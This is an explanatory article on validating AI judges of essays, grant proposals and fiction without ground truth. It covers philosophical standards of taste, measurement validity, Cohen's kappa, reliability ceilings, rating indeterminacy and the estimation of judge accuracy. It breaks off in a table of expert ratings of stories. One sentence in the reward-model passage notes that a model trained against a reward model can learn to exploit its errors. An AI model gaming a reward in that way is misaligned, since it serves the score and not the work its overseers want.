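# Validating machine judgments of quality where no ground truth exists

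## What it means to judge quality without a correct answer

A machine judge is an AI model that scores, compares or ranks pieces of work. Some machine judges follow written instructions, and others are trained for the task. Schools, companies and research groups use them on essays, short stories, research ideas and grant proposals. When the work is arithmetic or computer code, people can check a judge against ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the judges. Stories and research plans have no such answer, so people cannot mark a judge's verdicts right or wrong in this way.

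Suppose a research foundation receives 200 grant proposals, has money for 20, and uses a model to rank them by merit. To test the ranking, the foundation could run the model again and see whether the order holds. It could ask five experienced researchers to rate the same proposals. It could remove the methods section from a strong proposal and see whether that proposal drops in the ranking. It could also fund some proposals from the top and some from the bottom, and compare the results after ten years. These checks may disagree. The model might match the five researchers closely and still miss the projects that later mattered, and whether that counts as a failure depends on what the foundation means by merit.

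### Why the correct answer may be missing

In some cases there is no fact to find beyond people's responses. Hume sets out this position in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) before arguing against part of it. On this view, only one of a thousand opinions about a matter of fact is true, but a thousand different feelings about the same poem are all "right", because a feeling refers to nothing outside itself. If this is so, a judge of poems can be correct only about responses, and someone has to specify whose responses and in what circumstances.

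In other cases, the correct answer becomes known only after the judgment is made. When the foundation decides whether to fund a research project, nobody knows yet whether other people will build on the results. For most rejected proposals, nobody ever finds out, because the project does not happen without the money.

Cost is another obstacle. In three weeks, a specialist could find out whether a proposal repeats earlier work, or whether its experiment is large enough to detect the effect it looks for. The foundation cannot pay a specialist to spend three weeks on each of 200 proposals, but it could do this for ten and use the results to check the model.

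One proposal can raise all of these difficulties, and a single merit score mixes them together. Establishing whether the proposal is feasible takes a lot of work, its influence will become clear only later, and how interesting its question is may depend only on how interesting people find it.

In place of a correct answer, evaluators usually use a gold label, a single rating per item that they treat as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which several people rate each item, the evaluator combines their ratings into one, and high agreement between that label and the machine judge counts as good performance. The label has the same form whether it estimates a fact that is hard to establish directly, predicts one that is not yet known, or summarizes people's responses where there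 is no further fact. In the last case, it may hide disagreement among them.

### Machine judges and the verdicts they give

The simplest machine judge is a prompted model, which is a general-purpose language model given the item, instructions and a set of permitted answers. The prompt often also includes a few worked examples and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A prompted model needs no record of past decisions. Rewording its instructions in effect produces a different judge.

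Developers train a reward model on people's recorded preferences so that it can give a score or pick a winner. According to *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), they usually then train a second model to produce output that the reward model scores highly. The second model can therefore learn to exploit any error in the reward model.

A fine-tuned classifier is an existing model that developers have trained further on labelled examples, such as funded and unfunded proposals, to sort new items into those categories. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) train similar models on texts and records of which ones editors, juries or voters chose. They also build judges from small programs, which check things a computer can count, and from large banks of written criteria. A judge that works only from criteria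 is limited to what somebody thought to write down, whereas one trained on past choices can pick up anything that went with those choices, including things nobody would defend as a reason, such as the hour at which a writer posted a story.

These categories overlap. For example, Tong and colleagues' judge is a language model that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which will have more citations. They trained it on past citation counts and then used it as a reward model.

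A verdict can be a score or a pairwise comparison. A score rates one item on a scale, and scores can be compared only if a 7 means the same thing for the first proposal and the hundredth. A pairwise comparison identifies which of two items is better. Tong and colleagues prefer comparisons for research ideas because, they argue, no universal criterion exists for scoring a single idea, and people and models find it easier to choose between two.

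Tong and colleagues turn comparisons into a ranking with a round-robin tournament. Each of the *n* ideas meets every other, and its reward is its win rate, the number of wins divided by *n* − 1. Ranking 200 proposals this way takes 19,900 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, a common statistical alternative, works with fewer. It gives each item a strength *s*, sets the probability that item *i* beats item *j* at *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*), and estimates the strengths that best fit the recorded results.

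Both methods produce a ranking even when the comparisons run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A ranking also doesn't show how good the proposals are in absolute terms, since the best 20 take the top 20 places in a poor year as well as a good one.

### What makes a judgment right

**The joint verdict of qualified judges.** Hume accepted that beauty is not a property of objects, but he denied that all tastes are equal. He thought that ranking the translator and poet John Ogilby with Milton was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Tastes seem equal, he observed, only when the works being compared are close in merit. He explained that some qualities in objects are naturally fitted to please, and that most people miss them because of some defect of their own. For Hume, a true judge has good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, and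 freedom from prejudice. Such judges are rare, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the cask is emptied, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Both men had detected something real, but because their reports differed, a simple count of agreement would have given them a low score.

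An old objection is that this reasoning is circular, since we seem to need good taste to recognize a good judge. Hume replied that whether someone has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. The reply works better for practice and prejudice, which a person's history can reveal, than for delicacy, which would need independent confirmation like the key in the cask. It is also unsettled what Hume's standard is. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* identifies two in the essay, the general rules of art and the joint verdict, and examines how they fit together. An evaluator with both a rubric and a panel of reviewers faces much the same question whenever the two conflict.

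In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile turned the idea of a joint verdict into a research procedure, the consensual assessment technique. Her definition, which Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, quote, makes a product as creative as suitable observers, each judging alone, agree that it is. A suitable observer is someone who knows the domain. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, give the rules:

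- The judges have roughly equivalent experience of the domain.
- They work alone, with no training and no criteria from the researcher.
- They rate the products against one another, and not against the greatest works in the field.
- Each judge sees the products in a different random order.
- When the task is new, they also rate technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can tell whether "creative" is just another word for "well made".

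The ban on training matters most to the method's logic, because if a researcher teaches the judges to agree, their agreement is no longer evidence that they recognized the same thing.

Amabile's judges need familiarity with the domain rather than the rare gifts Hume required, and even children can judge paper collages. Their verdict holds only for one set of products at one time and place, while Hume wanted a standard that would last for centuries. Cseh and Jeffries point out that the technique leaves much open, including how many judges are enough, what sort of experience qualifies them, and whether a researcher may ever give them guidance. A foundation that chose five statisticians instead of five field biologists might well get a different standard of merit, and the definition provides no way to decide which panel to believe.

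**Later success.** Hume also treated lasting admiration as evidence of quality. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in Paris and London after local fashions and jealousies had died away. Tong and colleagues apply a similar test to scientific papers. They define a paper's impact as the total number of new citations it is expected to receive in all future years, which in practice means over a limited number of years. The better of two papers is the one with the higher total, and a judge is good to the extent that it picks that paper. Tong and colleagues pair papers from the same field and period, because older papers and those in busier fields collect more citations whatever their quality.

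Some researchers describe citations as a community's verdict and cite Hume in support. On this view, later success is a collective judgment that takes years to form. Success could also be defined more objectively, so that a medical project succeeds if the drug works, whatever other researchers think of it. Either way, the outcome is an imperfect sign of quality. Fashionable topics and famous names also attract citations, so a judge that had learned only to spot those could predict citations fairly well. Funding decisions are harder still to assess by their outcomes, because a grant helps bring about the success that later seems to justify it.

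Hume conceded that some differences in taste are not mistakes. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume called such diversity blameless and said that we look in vain for a standard to settle it. Guerdan and colleagues make a similar point about rating tasks. More than one rating of the same item is reasonable when the criteria are ambiguous or when raters disagree on principle, for instance about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one. This is known as rating indeterminacy. Their remedy begins by asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one.

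Even without a correct answer, a rating is wrong if no informed person would endorse it, and raters still have lapses of attention. The main difficulty is telling legitimate differences from errors, since the two look alike in a spreadsheet of scores. This matters a great deal to the foundation, because if one reviewer values bold projects and another values safe ones, averaging their scores can favour proposals that are a little of each and that neither reviewer would have chosen.

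Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that people know more than they can put into words, and that scientists pass on much of their craft as tacit knowledge. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compared the community of scientists to a body politic and described its work as the free cooperation of independent people. On this kind of view, a judgment of quality is right when it fits the standards the community follows in practice, which newcomers learn by taking part. Hume had similarly observed that critics all praise elegance and simplicity but disagree about particular works, because they attach different meanings to the words. People may therefore all accept a rubric made of such words and still disagree about how to apply it.

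The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that the word "tacit" covers too much, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he restates his division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could spell out if someone took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules for using a language. According to Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Collins locates this last kind in the society itself and sees individuals as drawing on it like parasites. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) objects that Collins confuses the collective with the social, and that his evidence shows only people interacting with one another.

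If Collins is right, a machine judge would probably need continuing contact with the community whose standards it applies, or its judgments would become outdated. His critic's view implies that a large enough stock of individual examples might be enough. Relational tacit knowledge is another reason for caution, because when a rubric fails to reproduce a community's choices, the missing part may be knowledge that nobody has yet stated rather than knowledge that nobody can state. Spangher and colleagues, who measure how far written criteria fall short of trained models, explicitly decline to call the shortfall tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense.

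This view is closely related to the joint verdict. Cseh and Jeffries report that Amabile herself believed experts share a tacit understanding of creativity, which is why she gave them no criteria.

### Reliability, validity and the case for a judge

Psychologists have long measured things that have no answer key, such as anxiety or intelligence, and two of their terms apply directly here. Reliability is how much repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree. Validity is how well a judgment measures the quality it is said to measure. A program that ranked proposals by word count would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same order every time, but few people would call it a valid judge of merit. Reliability and validity are unusually close in Amabile's technique, because it defines creativity by the agreement of suitable judges.

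*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes four ways to validate a test. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast a later outcome, and concurrent validity is how well they match another measure taken at about the same time. Content validity requires showing that the test's items are a fair sample of the subject. Construct validity is needed when no available outcome or body of content adequately defines the quality being measured, as is usually the case when judging a story or a research idea.

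Cronbach and Meehl give an example that bears closely on comparisons between machines and experts. In it, a psychologist shows patients a figure that contains dots, treats counting the dots as a sign of "compulsive rigidity", and checks this sign against a psychiatrist's ratings. It turns out that the psychiatrist called one patient rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to think that straightening a blotter was a better sign than counting dots. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, they share some common factor, but the correlation alone doesn't justify treating the ratings as the standard. Similarly, when a model agrees with a review panel, their judgments share some factor, which may be the quality of the science or the confidence of the prose.

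People can come to trust a measure more than the standard they first used to check it. They trusted the mercury thermometer at the start because it roughly matched what felt hot. They later trusted it over their own sensations because observers agreed better about the mercury than about how hot something felt, melting points became regular, and a theory of heat explained the expansion. A machine judge could in principle come to be trusted over the expert panel in the same way. Consistency alone would not be enough, as the word-count program shows. The machine's judgments would also have to make other things about the work more orderly or more predictable than the panel's ratings do.

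Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) unified the different kinds of validity into one concept. He argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a score, not of the test itself. A model's ranking of proposals might be a valid guide to which ones need a second reading but a poor basis for rejecting any. Messick named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure leaves out part of the quality, as a rubric for proposals would if it omitted originality. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something extraneous, such as length or polish, affects the scores. People can disagree about what counts as extraneous. Skill in explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Clear writing in a grant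 proposal is similarly ambiguous, since it may be decoration or a sign of clear thought.

Messick listed six aspects of validity that an evaluator can examine:

- **content:** whether the criteria cover the quality
- **substantive:** whether the scores arise by the process that the interpretation assumes
- **structural:** whether the way part-scores combine fits the quality
- **generalizability:** whether the meaning of the scores holds for other groups, settings and tasks
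- **external:** how the scores relate to other measures
- **consequential:** what happens when people use the scores

He required a convincing argument from the available evidence, which did not have to include every kind but could not rest on one kind alone. Michael Kane, another theorist of educational measurement, developed a way to make such an argument open to inspection. The evaluator writes down each step from the observed performance to the final decision, then tests the weakest ones. For the foundation, the steps would be roughly these: the model applied its criteria as intended; it would give much the same order on another day or with slightly different instructions; that order tracks merit and not merely skill in writing proposals; and funding the top 20 is a sensible use of the order. Strong support for one step does not support the others, since a model can rank proposals consistently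 from day to day and still rank them by something other than merit.

### Which evidence bears on which view

Someone who holds that the joint verdict is the standard will look first at comparisons with an expert panel, several qualified people who rate the same items independently. The more the panel's members disagree, the less closely any judge can match them. Controlled alterations also matter on this view, because they give the evaluator a known fact to check the judge against. The evaluator inserts a flaw and sees whether the judge's verdict changes.

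If quality means later success, the decisive test of a machine's judgments is their predictive validity, or how well they predict that success. Agreement with a panel is then only indirect evidence, as strong as the panel's own record of predicting success.

If more than one taste can be legitimate, a judge's match with the average rating is only weak evidence of its quality, and the relevant comparison is with the whole spread of reasonable ratings. The effect of using one judge for thousands of decisions also matters, since a judge that serves one legitimate taste very well may not serve the others at all.

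If the standard is a community's tacit knowledge, the best test of a judge is whether it can predict choices by that community that it has not seen. In that case, it is also informative to compare a judge that works from written criteria with one trained on past choices, because only the first requires someone to put the standard into words. Repeating the judgment is useful on all four views, but disagreement between raters is a defect on only some of them. A pluralist expects two good reviewers to differ, and worries only when the same reviewer, given the same proposal a month later, reaches a different verdict.

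## Measuring agreement when the experts disagree

When evaluators compare a machine judge with gold labels, they usually report the match rate, the share of items on which the judge's rating equals the label. This number is easy to read, but the procedure loses information at each step. A majority vote gives a 3–2 split and a unanimous panel the same label, so a judge that sides with two of five reviewers is penalized as much as one that contradicts all five. The match rate also includes agreement that guessing would produce. And if a reviewer found two ratings reasonable but had to choose one, the data don't record the other.

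### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a reviewer and a machine judge each sort 100 grant proposals into acceptable and unacceptable, and each calls 80 of them acceptable. They match on 76:

| | Reviewer: acceptable | Reviewer: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 68 | 12 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 12 | 8 |

If the two had decided independently, both would have said "acceptable" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the proposals and "unacceptable" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would have matched on 68% even if the judge knew nothing about merit. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

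*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed match rate and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. The judge improved on chance by 8 percentage points out of a possible 32, so kappa is only 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

A judge that accepted every proposal would match the reviewer on 80, four more than the judge in the table, but its kappa would be 0. The judge in the table caught 8 of the 20 proposals that the reviewer rejected, compared with the 4 expected by chance. Those 8 are the useful result if the foundation wants a judge to screen out weak proposals. The correction for chance is often large. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found kappa 33 to 41 percentage points below the match rate on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations.

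Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If the reviewer and the judge had each accepted 50 proposals and still matched on 76, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.52. Some statisticians regard this as a flaw, because the judge matches equally often in both cases. But when only 20 proposals are weak, a judge has few chances to show that it can recognize one. Kappas from panels with different acceptance rates are therefore hard to compare, and it helps if evaluators publish the whole table.

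Weighted kappa extends the idea to scales with more than two points. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with larger gaps between ratings counting for more. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it estimates chance disagreement from all the raters' pooled ratings. It can handle any number of raters, even if some skipped items.

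Correlation doesn't measure differences in leniency. If a judge gives every proposal two points more than the reviewer does, their correlation is 1, while weighted kappa and alpha both fall below 1. This leniency does no harm if the foundation funds the top 20 proposals, but if it funds every proposal that scores above 7, the judge's scores could lead it to fund more proposals than the reviewer's would.

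### The reliability ceiling

The reliability ceiling is the highest correlation with a panel that an ideal judge could reach, given how much the panel's members disagree. It follows from a simple model of ratings.

Write expert *i*'s rating of a proposal as *Xᵢ* = *T* + *Eᵢ*. *T* is the view the experts share, and *Eᵢ* is everything particular to that expert, including personal taste, mood and mistakes. Assume that the *E* terms have the same variance and are unrelated to *T* and to one another. Any correlation between two experts then comes from *T* alone, and it equals the share of the variance in ratings that *T* accounts for:

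*ρ* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

A judge whose scores tracked *T* perfectly would correlate with one expert at √*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between two experts. If *ρ* is 0.20, the ceiling is √0.20, or about 0.45.

Averaging several experts raises the ceiling, because their individual departures from the shared view partly cancel. With *k* experts, the variance of the *E* part falls to Var(*E*)/*k*, and the reliability of the average is

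*Rₖ* = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For three experts who correlate at 0.20, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.60/1.40 = 0.43, and the ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.65.

| Experts averaged | Ceiling if two experts correlate at 0.20 | Ceiling if two experts correlate at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The judge's own inconsistency lowers the figure further. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula covers both sources of noise:

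observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*judge × *R*panel)

The true correlation is the one an evaluator would find if both the judge and the panel were free of noise. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language-model judges' scores vary between runs on the same material, and that in the worst case they are almost arbitrary. If two runs of a judge correlate at 0.70, its ceiling against the three experts falls from 0.65 to about 0.55. Averaging five runs raises the ceiling to about 0.63, but does not reduce any bias that all the runs share.

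A judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other tracks their shared view only as well as a single expert does, though this level of agreement is often cited in a judge's favour. In this example, such a judge has a correlation of 0.20 with any one expert. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.45 gives its correlation with the shared view, which is also about 0.45, so the judge accounts for only a fifth of the variance in what the experts have in common. A perfect judge's correlation with any one expert would be 0.45, more than twice as high. The foundation convened a panel because it did not want to rely on a single noisy reviewer.

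The standard a judge has to meet falls further when an evaluator compares the wrong numbers. A fourth expert, as noisy as the others, would correlate with the average of the first three at 0.45 × 0.65, or about 0.29. A judge that also reaches 0.29 is no better than any one expert, but it seems to beat them because they correlate with one another at only 0.20. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to leave one expert out and compare both that expert and the judge with the average of the rest.

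An evaluator should be cautious about dividing by a ceiling, because the ceiling is itself an estimate. If two experts rate 30 proposals and their ratings correlate at 0.20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.52. Even with 200 proposals it runs from about 0.06 to 0.33, which puts the ceiling for one expert between 0.25 and 0.57. If the estimate is too low, dividing by it can make a mediocre judge appear nearly perfect, and can even push the corrected correlation above 1. The ceiling also depends on which proposals the experts rate. If the foundation has already removed the weak ones, the rest differ less in merit, and the experts' ratings will correlate less than they would have on the full set.

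The ceiling applies to a judge that tracks what the panel has in common. A judge that imitates one expert can exceed it when compared with that expert. Suppose an expert rates the same proposals again a month later, without remembering the first ratings, and the two sets correlate at 0.70. About 20% of the variance in that expert's ratings is then shared with colleagues, 50% is stable personal taste, and 30% is noise. A model that learned this expert's taste perfectly could reach a correlation of √0.70, or about 0.84, with the expert's ratings. Someone who defines merit as the experts' joint verdict will count the 50% as error, while a pluralist will count most of it as legitimate judgment. A second round of ratings at least shows how much of the variance they disagree about.

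### When more than one rating is reasonable

Kappa and the ceiling both use the ratings as recorded. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of their work on gold labels, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how raters choose those ratings. They use "forced choice" for the usual format, which permits only one answer, and "response set" for all the options a rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are "yes", "no" and "both".

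Guerdan and colleagues divide the process behind a forced-choice rating into three stages:

1. **Interpretation.** The rater reads the item and the criteria and arrives at a stable response set, the options that this person would consistently endorse when working carefully.
2. **Error.** Through inattention or a slip, the rater may end up with a different set.
3. **Forced selection.** The rater picks one option from the set.

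The model is *O* = *F*(*Eθ*). For a given item, *θ* lists the proportion of raters who hold each stable response set. The matrix *E* gives the probability that error turns one set into another, and *F* gives the probability that a rater with a particular set picks each option. *O* lists the resulting proportion of raters who pick each option. The model assumes that *E* and *F* are the same for all raters of an item, which is a simplification, since some raters are more careless than others.

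An evaluator who uses forced choice sees only *O*. Suppose 40% of reviewers tick "fund" and 60% tick "reject". All of them may be firm in their choice, or only 30% may be firmly against while another 30% find both answers reasonable and reject when in doubt. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody makes errors, the evaluator can recover *θ* from *O* only when the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set contains exactly one option. Adding raters does not help, because both situations produce the same percentages.

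Losing this information can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. The following case uses response sets from one of the paper's worked examples. An evaluator can get percentages for a machine judge by running it many times on the same proposal.

| | Only "fund" | Only "reject" | Both reasonable | When torn, picks | Forced choice: fund / reject | Finds reasonable: fund / reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
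| Reviewers | 40% | 50% | 10% | reject | 40% / 60% | 50% / 60% |
| Judge A | 0% | 60% | 40% | fund | 40% / 60% | 40% / 100% |
| Judge B | 40% | 50% | 10% | fund | 50% / 50% | 50% / 60% |

Judge A's forced choices match the reviewers' exactly. Judge B's response sets are identical to the reviewers', but its forced choices differ because it breaks ties differently. Judge A finds rejection reasonable every time, and its forced choices match the reviewers' only because two differences cancel out. This would matter if the foundation passed a proposal to the next round whenever at least 45% of reviewers considered funding reasonable. Under that rule, the proposal would pass based on the reviewers' or Judge B's response sets, but not Judge A's.

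Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the last column. For each option, the evaluator takes the difference between the share of people who endorse it and the share of the judge's runs that do, then squares it. The average of these squares, the mean squared error, is 0 for Judge B and 0.085 for Judge A. It also penalizes a judge that endorses every option, because not everyone does.

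A simulation of 50 judges on 100 items examined when the choice of measure matters. All the measures led to about equally good choices of judge when the task was fully specified, or when raters could find several options reasonable but people and machines broke ties in the same direction. When people and machines broke ties in opposite directions, using match rates and similar statistics often led to the choice of an inferior judge. Careless human ratings did less damage than might be expected, since every judge was compared against the same faulty ratings. One rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three on a task that left room for interpretation, so clear criteria also saved money.

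On real data from 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets, though many of the gaps will have been smaller. In an example accompanying the code Guerdan released, the standard method ranks the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

How far to trust the correction depends on where the response sets come from. Existing collections of human ratings mostly contain forced choices, so an evaluator has to reconstruct the sets by assuming how often a rater who ticked one option would have accepted another. The team's first preprint shows that this assumption, which its data could not test, can change which measure picks the better judge. It used online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and measured each judge's consistency, meaning how often its decisions to allow or suppress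 a comment matched those implied by the human ratings. If people who had not ticked "toxic" would never have accepted that label, choosing a judge by match rate gave a consistency of 0.61, while choosing by mean squared error gave 0.06. If 40% of them would have accepted it, the figures were 0.42 and 0.96.

Evaluators can measure that quantity instead of assuming it. The notes to Guerdan's code suggest that about 100 items rated in both formats are enough for a reasonable reconstruction. If evaluators can't collect those ratings, the notes recommend using Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the full distribution of forced choices rather than majority votes.

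Response sets work well for pairwise comparisons, since a reader can easily say that either of two stories could reasonably win. They are harder to use with a merit scale from 1 to 10, which allows 1,023 different response sets, because estimating how common each one is would take a great many ratings. Guerdan and colleagues designed their framework for short lists of options, and it does not cover continuous scales or written feedback. The framework also relies on raters using the word "reasonable" in a similar way. Some reviewers may tick both boxes to finish sooner, rather than because they find both options reasonable.

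### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

Some methods can estimate how accurate raters are without treating anyone's ratings as correct. They assume that a correct answer exists, even if nobody knows it. They could apply to whether a proposed experiment is large enough to detect the effect being studied, but they make little sense for a question where the only facts are people's responses.

Take three judges who each say whether an experiment is large enough. Suppose that they err independently, and that each is equally likely to err whether the experiment is adequate or not. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and they agree on a share *a*₁₂ of the proposals, then

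2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

The three pairs of judges give three such equations, which the evaluator can solve for the three accuracies:

(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1)

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of proposals, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. The equations have a second solution, in which the judges are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To rule it out, the evaluator must assume the judges do better than chance.

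In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, which handles several categories and allows for raters who make some mistakes more often than others. It starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses the error rates to revise the probable answer for each item, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. The method still assumes that, among items with the same correct answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

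A year later, the biostatisticians Hui and Walter showed that two raters can be enough if they judge two groups of items that contain different proportions of positive cases. Their method came from medical testing, where a disease may have no perfect test. Two tests give six independent proportions, three in each group, and there are six unknowns: the proportion of positive cases in each group and two error rates for each test. Hui and Walter assumed that the tests err independently and that each test's error rates are the same in both groups. The second assumption would be doubtful if a foundation used an open call and a shortlist as its two groups, because the weak proposals that reach a shortlist are probably the ones whose flaws are hard to see.

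Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask in *LLMs Judging LLMs* when judges' scores are enough to rank candidates, which is a weaker goal than finding a judge's exact accuracy. The candidates are language models that each answer many questions, and each answer has a true score that nobody observes. A judge gives a certain mix of scores to answers at each true level, and the mix of scores a candidate receives is a weighted average of those mixes.

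When answers are either good or bad, an imperfect judge can still rank candidates correctly. Suppose a judge approves 70% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. A candidate whose answers are 60% good will get 58% approval, and one whose answers are 30% good will get 49%. The order will be right for any pair of approval rates, as long as the judge approves good answers more often than bad ones. The evaluator doesn't need to know the rates, but the judge must apply the same rates to every candidate, an assumption that Vossler and colleagues call strong constancy. They prove that two judges and four candidates are enough to get the correct ranking when a judge behaves differently on its own answers.

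With three or more levels this guarantee fails. Suppose a judge scores proposals from two institutes on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | True average if the judge is perfect | True average if it confuses 2s and 3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| Institute B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.00 | 2.15 |

The last column assumes that the judge recognizes every 1 but mistakes a 2 for a 3, or a 3 for a 2, three times in ten. Both accounts of the judge fit the observed scores exactly but give opposite rankings of the institutes. Scoring more proposals cannot show which account is correct. Vossler and colleagues represent a three-level judge as a triangle, with one corner for each true level and the candidates as points inside it. Several different triangles can enclose the same points, and the ranking may depend on which triangle is correct.

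One practical approach is a Bayesian method that starts from a range of assumptions about the judges and shows how far the ranking of candidates depends on them. It was tested on five benchmarks with known correct answers, reference solutions or human ratings, which were withheld from the judges. Greatly relaxing the assumption that judges treat all candidates alike hardly changed the rankings on three benchmarks, where the correlations between the original and new orders were above 0.95. On the other two, MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.86. The candidates had similar scores on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, so small changes in the assumptions could reorder them.

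They also checked how often a method's 95% intervals contained a candidate's true rank, which should be about 95% of the time. The bootstrap, a standard alternative, repeatedly resamples the questions to measure how much the ranking changes.

| Benchmark | Material | Bayesian method | Bootstrap | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | multiple-choice questions | 89% | 56% | 39% |
| MMLU Pro | multiple-choice questions | 100% | 47% | 47% |
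| Omni-MATH | mathematics problems | 74% | 37% | 37% |
| SummEval | summaries | 92% | 73% | 77% |
| MT-Bench | conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rankings themselves improved less. On GPQA, the Bayesian method's ranking correlated with the true one at 0.916, slightly below the 0.922 from averaging the judges' scores. The main gain is more realistic estimates of uncertainty, though on Omni-MATH even the wider intervals missed the true rank about a quarter of the time. The method ranks sources of work by their average quality, so a foundation could use it to compare 20 institutes that each submit many proposals, but not to choose among 200 individual proposals.

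Shared errors can distort all these estimates. If the first two of the judges who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time are language models that both favor confident prose, they might be wrong together on 8% of the proposals instead of the 2% that independence would produce. Their agreement would rise from 74% to 86%, although neither had become more or less accurate. The equations would then estimate their accuracy at 99% and 87%, and the third judge's at 66%. They overrate the two models because the models make the same mistakes, and underrate the judge who doesn't share them. Three copies of one model that agree every time would be rated 100% accurate, whatever their real accuracy.

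Adding judges helps only partly. Four judges give six pairwise agreement rates but only four accuracies to estimate, so an error that two judges share may show up as a poor fit. An error common to all four would not show up this way, because the calculation treats whatever the judges have in common as the correct answer. Vossler and colleagues accept that some dependence is likely, since developers train language models on similar data. Their model allows for a shared bias for or against a candidate, but evaluators cannot estimate its strength from the scores alone, so the results depend heavily on the range they assume for it.

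A few independently established answers can reveal an error that all the judges share. The foundation can have specialists check ten randomly chosen proposals, then compare their findings with the verdicts of a judge that the calculation estimates to be 95% accurate. If that estimate is correct, the judge would get six or fewer of the ten right only about one time in a thousand.

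## Machine judges and readers of fiction and poetry

No specialist can supply independently established answers for fiction, so evaluators check a machine judge by comparing its judgments with those of readers. What this comparison can show depends on how much the readers agree with each other, which varies with the criterion and the kind of reader.

### How far readers agree

Some of the most detailed figures for experts come from an early study, *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023). Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed ways to measure creativity in a story, and the researchers condensed these into 14 yes-or-no tests. Ten other experts, including professors of creative writing and literary agents, then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve of the stories had appeared in *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had each written another 12 to the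 same one-sentence plots. Three experts read each story without knowing who had written it. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, shows how far they agreed:

| Test | Agreement (kappa) | *New Yorker* stories that passed | Best model's stories that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theme and content | 0.66 | 75% | 19% |
| More than one level of meaning | 0.66 | 89% | 11% |
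| An ending that feels earned | 0.48 | 92% | 33% |
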